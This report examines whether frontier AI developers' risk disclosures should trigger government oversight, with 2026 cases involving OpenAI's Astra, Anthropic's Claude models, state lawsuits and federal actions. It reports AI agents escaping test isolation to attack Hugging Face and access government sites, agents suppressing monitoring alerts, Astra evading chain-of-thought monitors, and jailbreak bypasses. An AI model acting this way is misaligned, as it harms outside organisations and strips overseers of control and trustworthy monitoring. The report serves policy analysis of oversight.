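# Whether frontier AI developers' disclosures about their models' risks should trigger stronger government oversight

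## What do frontier developers disclose about risk, and what could a disclosure trigger?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before releasing a model, these companies test whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon, and whether it stays within its instructions. Much of what governments and the public know about such dangers comes from the companies' disclosures, which are any statements they make about their models' risks, whether public or confidential, voluntary or required by law.

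On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People disagree about what should follow such a disclosure. The company's own precautions may be enough, or the disclosure may call for an official inquiry, an inspection, a new legal duty or a halt.

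### The kinds of disclosure

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company does not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies have revised their frameworks.

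A system card applies the framework to a particular model. The developer publishes it with the model, and it contains test results, a description of the safeguards and the company's judgements of risk. The developer can also amend it after launch. OpenAI (2026) amended the Astra card on 22 September, to note that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and again on 29 September. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports that assess risk across several models, with some passages redacted. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the scope of the redactions.

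Incident reports disclose that a model has caused harm, escaped control or come close to either. In one example, covered in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should also report harms that did not materialise. They pointed out that the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, recorded only tangible harms from systems already in use.

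Finally, developers send confidential reports to governments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) studied models that companies use internally to write code, generate training data or evaluate other models. They note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but does not specify what information about the deployments to include. They recommend that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, since a full public account of safeguards could help attackers evade them. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about training runs only with governments. Evidence about risks and mitigations would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers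 that agree to report in return.

### Capabilities, safeguards and incidents

A single system card can contain claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what has already gone wrong. Each type of claim requires different evidence to confirm or refute it.

An outsider can check a capability claim by repeating the test or running a better one, which is easiest when the claim is positive. If a company reports that its model wrote a working attack on a browser, someone with a copy of the attack can run it. A claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to confirm, because a failed test may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, or that the model held back. Outside testing also covers less than a launch announcement might suggest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's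 Claude Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks for its capability testing. It looked at whether the model would speed up AI research, and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Claims about a model's safeguards need to be tested by attacking them. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts built to get past a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is only as informative as the set of attacks used, and a new technique could quickly lower it. Charnock and colleagues describe how government testers in Britain and the United States, given access to non-public versions of Anthropic's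 and OpenAI's classifiers, found universal jailbreaks that the companies then used to strengthen their defences. They also cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Checking a reported incident means examining logs and messages and talking to the people affected, but the developer usually holds the logs. Sometimes an outside victim can give its own account, as when OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If only the developer knows about an incident and doesn't disclose it, outsiders have little way of finding out.

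### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, a day after the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then still in development. Under the framework a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no person helping, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for many of the hardened critical systems in actual use. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)
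- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and execute novel cyberattack strategies from end to end against hardened targets.

At that point OpenAI had preliminary results from a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and published no scores. It still acted, in effect making a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began isolating test environments and strengthening the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and set up monitoring of all the model's agentic uses, including training and evaluation. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

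The evidence had grown considerably by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and during it discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began disclosing to the maintainers. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

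On this basis OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. The results are concrete, and the software's maintainers can confirm some of them. But the threshold's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the published examples come from browser software and one operating system, so the conclusion must have rested partly on expert judgement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the designation from a company briefing, so it does not independently test the claim.

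OpenAI then limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers, with wider access planned for defenders. It also added monitors that can stop a task if the model appears to exceed its authority. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, but that was after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the break-in and the preliminary finding on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

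OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued that day, discloses a weakness in the company's monitoring. The monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before acting, but Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added that these results came largely from adversarial tests and that Astra was, overall, less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The overview therefore gives officials a strong claim about Astra's capabilities, but its claim about the safeguards has a known weakness.

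### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, "with some uncertainty", not CB-2.

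Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict. In its summary, the company argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Those weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human expertise.

Much therefore depends on how well Anthropic had tested the earlier model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes automated and human-run evaluations of whether the model would let a well-resourced team do without extremely specialised experts. The reviewers highlighted Anthropic's reliance on the human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from a system card of 28 May. Studies with human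 participants test more directly whether a model can replace an expert, but they are hard for outsiders to repeat, and a negative finding such as "falls short" is the kind that most needs replication. METR's test of Opus 5.5 does not provide that check because it covered AI research, not biology.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research runs into the restrictions can apply to a verification programme. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment. The CB-1 designation alone does not seem to determine which safeguards a model gets. On its transparency pages, Anthropic states that it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having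 CB-1 capabilities too, but released it with the protections used for the older Opus 5.

### From a disclosure to a government response

A trigger is a stated event that requires or allows a government to increase its oversight. The frameworks already contain similar triggers for the companies themselves. OpenAI's own policy, for example, required extra safeguards once Astra was rated Critical. A government trigger would require or allow the government to respond to the same finding. The possible responses range from light to heavy.

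The mildest response a disclosure could trigger is a request for information. After the Opus 5.5 card, for example, an agency could ask Anthropic which weaknesses ruled out CB-2 and how close the model came on each. Answering would take some staff time, and little would be lost if the worry proved groundless.

The next step is an inspection, in which officials or experts working for them examine the model, records and security arrangements directly. In Astra's case, they could rerun the browser tests, try to evade the monitors and check whether the isolation promised on 7 August was in place. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation, where regulators have authority to conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technologies.

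A binding duty goes further by making voluntary safeguards compulsory. OpenAI, for example, chose to monitor every agentic use of Astra and to limit its most advanced cyber functions. A government could require those measures, so that the company could not drop them under commercial pressure.

The strongest response is a restriction or halt, in which officials bar a release, limit who may use a model or stop a training run. Astra's abilities also help defenders find and repair flaws, and a wrongly imposed halt would delay that work. A government could reasonably want evidence beyond the company's own statements before going this far, and the weaker responses are one way to get it.

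Triggers also differ in how much discretion they leave to officials. An automatic trigger requires a set response to an event, while a discretionary one lets an agency decide whether to act. An automatic trigger is predictable and does not depend on an official's willingness to act, but it depends heavily on the company's choice of words. If a law had required an inspection whenever a developer announced that a model met its highest cyber threshold, inspectors would have started work on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. If the law had also covered statements that the developer "cannot rule out" that a model meets the threshold, they would have had 27 days before the release. For Opus 5.5, a trigger tied to the system card would have given inspectors no time before launch, because Anthropic published the card the same day. The threshold level also matters, since a trigger set at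 CB-1 would have covered Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while one set at CB-2 would have covered none of them.

A discretionary trigger lets officials weigh such details if they have the capacity to do so. Kolt and colleagues say a government body receiving this kind of report needs secure handling of sensitive information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. In their scheme, a report of new cyber or biological capabilities might lead national security experts to propose additional evaluations or governance measures, a discretionary response near the bottom of the ladder.

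A disclosure can prompt action against the company that made it, but it can also serve as an argument for legislation covering every frontier developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. Companies sometimes invite this wider use. An earlier risk report by Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6, has sections connecting the company's own risks to its recommendations for industry-wide safety. The two uses need different evidence. To restrict Astra, a regulator should have good grounds for believing that Astra is dangerous even with its actual safeguards. A legislature could accept OpenAI's judgement that those safeguards are adequate and still conclude that other developers will soon have models as capable, perhaps with weaker protections. It would then have to define the danger itself, because "Critical" and "CB-2" are terms from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks, which don't bind other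 developers.

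## How have governments responded to disclosures so far?

Officials who responded to AI risks in 2026 mostly used existing powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls, consumer protection law and the law of public nuisance. Developers' own disclosures prompted some of these responses, but an outsider's report apparently prompted one, and in another case the victim of an attack spoke before the developer did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly began an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the year's best-known incident. A trigger tied only to developers' statements would therefore have missed some of these cases.

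### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

Anthropic published its account of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In early June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the voluntary vetting of AI models before release. He had postponed the signing in May, according to the government technology news site Nextgov, so the order was probably close to its final form within weeks of Anthropic's account.

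Those dates fit two explanations. Anthropic's account may have alarmed officials, who then drafted an order quickly. Or officials may already have been working on vetting, in which case the account at most sped up their work or changed the order's text. The dates alone don't show which explanation is correct, so the order is not a proven response to Anthropic's account.

The response was mild in both cases. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme without breaking the law. One advantage of pre-release vetting over reading system cards is that officials see the model before the public does. But it applies only to companies that agree to it, and it doesn't by itself give officials the power to stop a release.

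### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Within days, the federal government took a much harsher measure. On 13 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government, citing national security, had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic would therefore disable both models for all customers.

Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the order. The company received it at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and was required to suspend all access to the two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. (American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, so such an order can apply inside the country.) The order didn't restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic switched both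 models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

No developer's disclosure seems to have prompted the order. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic thought the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls, and it reviewed a report that it took to be the source of the order. The company had received only a verbal description of one limited bypass.

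Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it, calling it the result of a misunderstanding. It argued that the problems officials had shown it were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that defenders used the same capability every day. Before release, it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safety systems with the US government, Britain's AI safety body and other groups, and nobody had found a complete bypass. Anthropic suspected that no company could currently build a model with perfect resistance to bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

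The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most important part of this argument and the easiest to check, since someone could give both models the same task. If Anthropic was right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders but little from attackers, who could turn to another model. But this account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government may have had information it left out of the letter. Even if nobody had found a complete bypass, as Anthropic says, a partial one could have been dangerous.

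The episode also shows a limit of vetting. Anthropic says the US government helped test the model's safeguards before release, but this did not prevent an abrupt suspension afterwards. Either the testers missed a weakness, or they found it and other officials judged it more severely.

Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to the two models, on 1 September, so the directive did not lead to a lasting ban on the model family.

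### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part.

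OpenAI's August technical report, published alongside an independent investigation by METR, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

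OpenAI's finding came a week after the attack ended. By OpenAI's own account, as California describes it, the company learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Requiring developers to report incidents would not have informed a regulator any sooner, because OpenAI didn't know it had lost control. Any report would have depended on the victim having good enough security to notice the intrusion.

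American states reacted before any federal body announced action over the attack. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, coalition member Alabama went further and made public a subpoena to the company over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

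California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, opened a formal investigation of the incident. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that it had found unexpected activity by its agents on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found the activity during a review of its models' behaviour. This later disclosure may have affected the scope of the subpoena, which was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, but Bonta had already been investigating the July attack.

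Officials also used the same disclosures to argue for new laws. California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for immediate regulation of large AI models and their developers. He cited reports of critical cyber safety incidents at several frontier developers and insiders' warnings about the pace of development. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on safeguards for AI systems and an executive order to speed up the state's AI oversight, including research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. These measures came amid general worry about AI escaping human control, and it is hard to say how much of that worry was due to the Hugging Face attack.

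US Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The European Union also requested information. Both responses are among the weaker forms of oversight, and neither by itself requires a company to change how it tests models.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit makes two claims under general state law rather than under a reporting duty specific to AI. California's SB 53 imposes such a duty, but it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

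The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. For that claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

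California wants an injunction that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation the state proves. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations by the number of people whom misleading statements reached. Either way, the injunction is probably the more important demand, since it could make OpenAI's voluntary precautions mandatory.

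In October 2025, after investigating for about a year and a half, Bonta had already secured concessions from OpenAI over its corporate restructuring, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). California had financial reasons to be lenient with the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

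### How the complaint uses OpenAI's own statements

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses several kinds of statement by OpenAI for different purposes in its argument.

Bonta uses OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence that the company misled people. OpenAI had said that it robustly monitored its models and that its secure research environments would keep them from causing damage outside. The complaint contrasts those statements with the July attack and with signs, in the weeks before it, that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed these signs. If the state can prove this allegation, it will be strong evidence because it concerns the safeguards OpenAI had described.

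The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This argument is weaker on its own, since a company can sincerely warn that AI will make cyberattacks easier without knowing that its own test environment has a security flaw. The warnings are more damaging when combined with the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly left out or removed protections while experimenting with its models.

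Bonta also cites two disclosures that OpenAI made after the attack, according to the Associated Press. In early October the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither disclosure can show what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence for an injunction, since they suggest that the danger continues.

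According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When Bonta announced the suit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The incidents may not all have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack, although Bonta's wording could suggest that they were. A loss of control may include an agent briefly stepping outside its permitted environment as well as one spending days breaking into another company. Without a description of each case, it is hard to tell from the number how much harm occurred.

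It could also be too low. California says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing selected security incidents.

OpenAI describes its conduct very differently. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that since July it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour in its models. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and notified affected organisations. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the records an investigator has asked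 for. The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI owes the state beyond what it has chosen to publish.

Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The objection has some merit, since California sued only OpenAI, although it said it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 12 November, four days before California sued, several advocacy groups filed their own suit under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Drawing on press reports, it lists incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote count data from Georgia, both of which involved Anthropic's models.

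A practice can be unlawful even if competitors share it, so the comparison with competitors doesn't refute the state's case. It does raise a question of fairness, because OpenAI itself gave the state the number 80, and a developer that had counted less carefully would have given the state less to quote. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible clearly prompted California's action. The state's investigation then led OpenAI to supply the count of incidents, which the state used in its lawsuit. Even when a government responds to a first disclosure only with questions, the answers can provide evidence for a much stronger response.

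### The Australian Medicare portal

Some of the activity that California complains of took place in Australia before July. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The state's complaint refers to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and, according to IBTimes UK, alleges that OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

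The public learned of the access about three months later. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a BBC report of 23 September on an OpenAI agent that had "infiltrated" an Australian government website, and a New York Times report of the same day on four other targets that OpenAI's models had tried to breach. A hearing followed in October, so most of the delay in the official response came before the news was public.

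According to California, OpenAI and third parties identified incidents of this kind only after the Hugging Face attack. A reporting duty would therefore have helped only if someone had detected the Australian access in time. If someone had noticed and reported it in June, officials would have had a warning several weeks before the larger attack. They might not have acted on it, but a regulator that knew of one escape could have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests.

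The incident affected Australia, but California was best placed to act on it because OpenAI's models, records and staff are mainly there. Australia could hold a hearing and ask questions, while California brought the incident before a court. Countries without a frontier developer of their own may often have to rely on another government in this way.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The news came a day after the leaders of several of these companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, and in the same week as California's subpoena. The timing made the investigation look like a reaction to the summer's incidents.

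Axios, however, reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. If so, the disclosure cannot have prompted the probe, which was at least ten weeks old when the official confirmed it. Later disclosures by OpenAI and others may still have affected which documents the agency wanted or how quickly it moved.

The FTC enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a special AI trigger to open an inquiry. General powers like these have the advantage of letting an agency act on its own suspicions, but nothing obliges it to examine a particular disclosure, and outsiders may not find out for months whether it has.

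### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

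In the week of the meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Reports of models acting outside their instructions had therefore become a federal concern. But the leaders addressed their warning to every company, after months of such reports, so it is difficult to attribute it to one disclosure.

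The warning differs from the other responses because it is about disclosure itself. California and the FTC can investigate what a company did or what it told the public, but the force's leaders were telling companies that a slow report would itself count against them. Similarly, The Straits Times reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT. That case concerns a user's conduct rather than a model's.

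Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which developers report to the government. It should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
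- control of models and accountability for them.

So far this is a plan for receiving information. According to the White House account that Stan cites, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A company that reports late would break no new federal duty, and the warning relies on agencies' existing powers. The June directive suggests that those powers can be considerable, since one letter cut off every user's access to two of Anthropic's models. But officials invoked national security then, and the same power may not suit a company whose only fault is a late report.

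How much the reporting system changes will depend on details that the force has yet to settle. One is when the reporting period starts, which determines whether a report counts as "delayed". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI announced the incident one day after it identified its agents but eight days after the attack ended. The announcement would have counted as prompt under a deadline that ran from OpenAI's discovery, but might have counted as late under one that ran from the attack. The second kind of deadline would also have given OpenAI more reason to watch its agents closely.

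The six cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who disclosed first | Time before government action | Action and power used | Did disclosure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in April | Up to two months | Executive order on voluntary vetting, signed in June | Possibly; the dates alone do not show it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Apparently an outsider who reported a bypass | Unclear | Export-control directive of 12 June, citing national security | Apparently the outside report did; no developer's disclosure is known to have |
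| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI followed on 21 July | From OpenAI's announcement: 34 days to Alabama's subpoena, about ten weeks to California's, 118 days to California's lawsuit | State subpoenas; lawsuit under unfair competition and public nuisance law; Senate probe; EU information requests | Yes, and California's inquiry then drew out further disclosures |
| Australian Medicare portal | Public by 23 September, about three months after the access | Weeks after the news became public | October hearing; California also cites the access in its lawsuit | Yes, once the news was out |
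| FTC probe | Does not apply | Under way before 21 July, according to Axios | Federal investigation of several developers | Not the Hugging Face disclosure, if Axios is right |
| Super Intelligence Force | Several incidents, disclosed by different parties | Months after the first reports | Warning on delayed notification and a planned reporting system; no new rules | Probably in part, through the build-up of incidents |

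## Does a company's own warning justify stronger oversight?

The events of 2026 show that a company's warning can lead to government action, but a warning might still be a poor reason to act. Those who want warnings to trigger stronger oversight rely mostly on the quality of a developer's evidence. Opponents question the developer's motives and governments' competence, and they worry about the effect on the race with China. Others would oversee large developers whether or not they had warned of anything.

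### What the developer knows and what its warning costs

The simplest argument is that a government should act on the best evidence of danger it can get, and the developer has most of that evidence because it ran the tests, holds the logs and can use the model with its safeguards switched off. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the public relies on large developers to understand the risks, and probably will for the foreseeable future, even if independent auditing grows far beyond its present size. So when the developer reports a danger, the government has reason to act.

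But the developer that knows a model best isn't necessarily the best judge of how much danger the model adds, because that also depends on what an attacker could do without it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, discusses a widely reported MIT exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The students got worrying answers, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They were writing about much weaker models than today's, so we can infer little from their result about Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Judging how much danger a model adds still requires a comparison like theirs, which developers' tests don't always include.

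A second argument concerns the cost of a warning to the company that gives it:

- Companies seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.
- A warning about its own model can damage a developer, by putting off customers or attracting regulators.
- A developer that issues such a warning therefore probably believes it, and officials should give it more weight than they would give a reassurance.

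American courts use similar reasoning. They generally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so strongly against the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they thought it was true. Applied to a company's warning, this reasoning suggests that the company believes what it says, though it could still be mistaken.

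Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has also said that Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to add security measures, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute over this record between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. By his account, Amodei listed sacrifices such as strict filtering of biology requests, the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough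 assurance about risk. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Even if all of those choices were sincere, a warning can also serve a company's interest. A company that says its model can find unknown flaws in hardened software is also saying that the model is very good, and organisations that defend networks will pay for such a model. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The company issued some of its most serious warnings during those months. Its sales might have grown even faster without them, but given this growth, it is hard to assume that a warning about capability costs a company much in sales.

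An admission that safeguards failed differs from a claim about capability because no customer pays more for it. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by disclosing that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when told to, and its count of more than 80 losses of control ended up in California's lawsuit. The argument that a warning is credible because it runs against the company's interest is therefore much stronger for admissions about safeguards and incidents than for claims about capability. Astra's Critical designation falls somewhere between the two, because it advertised the model's skill but also brought pauses and restrictions.

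### Capability findings and if-then commitments

Any law aimed at dangerous models has to identify them. Several early proposals used training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and an amendment added that this computing must have cost at least $100 million. Supporters of a capability trigger argue that a finding about what a model can do would be a better trigger than compute, because danger depends on capability and compute no longer predicts capability well.

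Ball and Ramakrishnan provide much of the evidence against using training compute as the threshold. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also do better when they have more time to think about each question, which training compute doesn't measure. A law would have to settle disputes over how to count training compute, such as whether to include the computing that produced synthetic training data, or whether to count the same stretch of training twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

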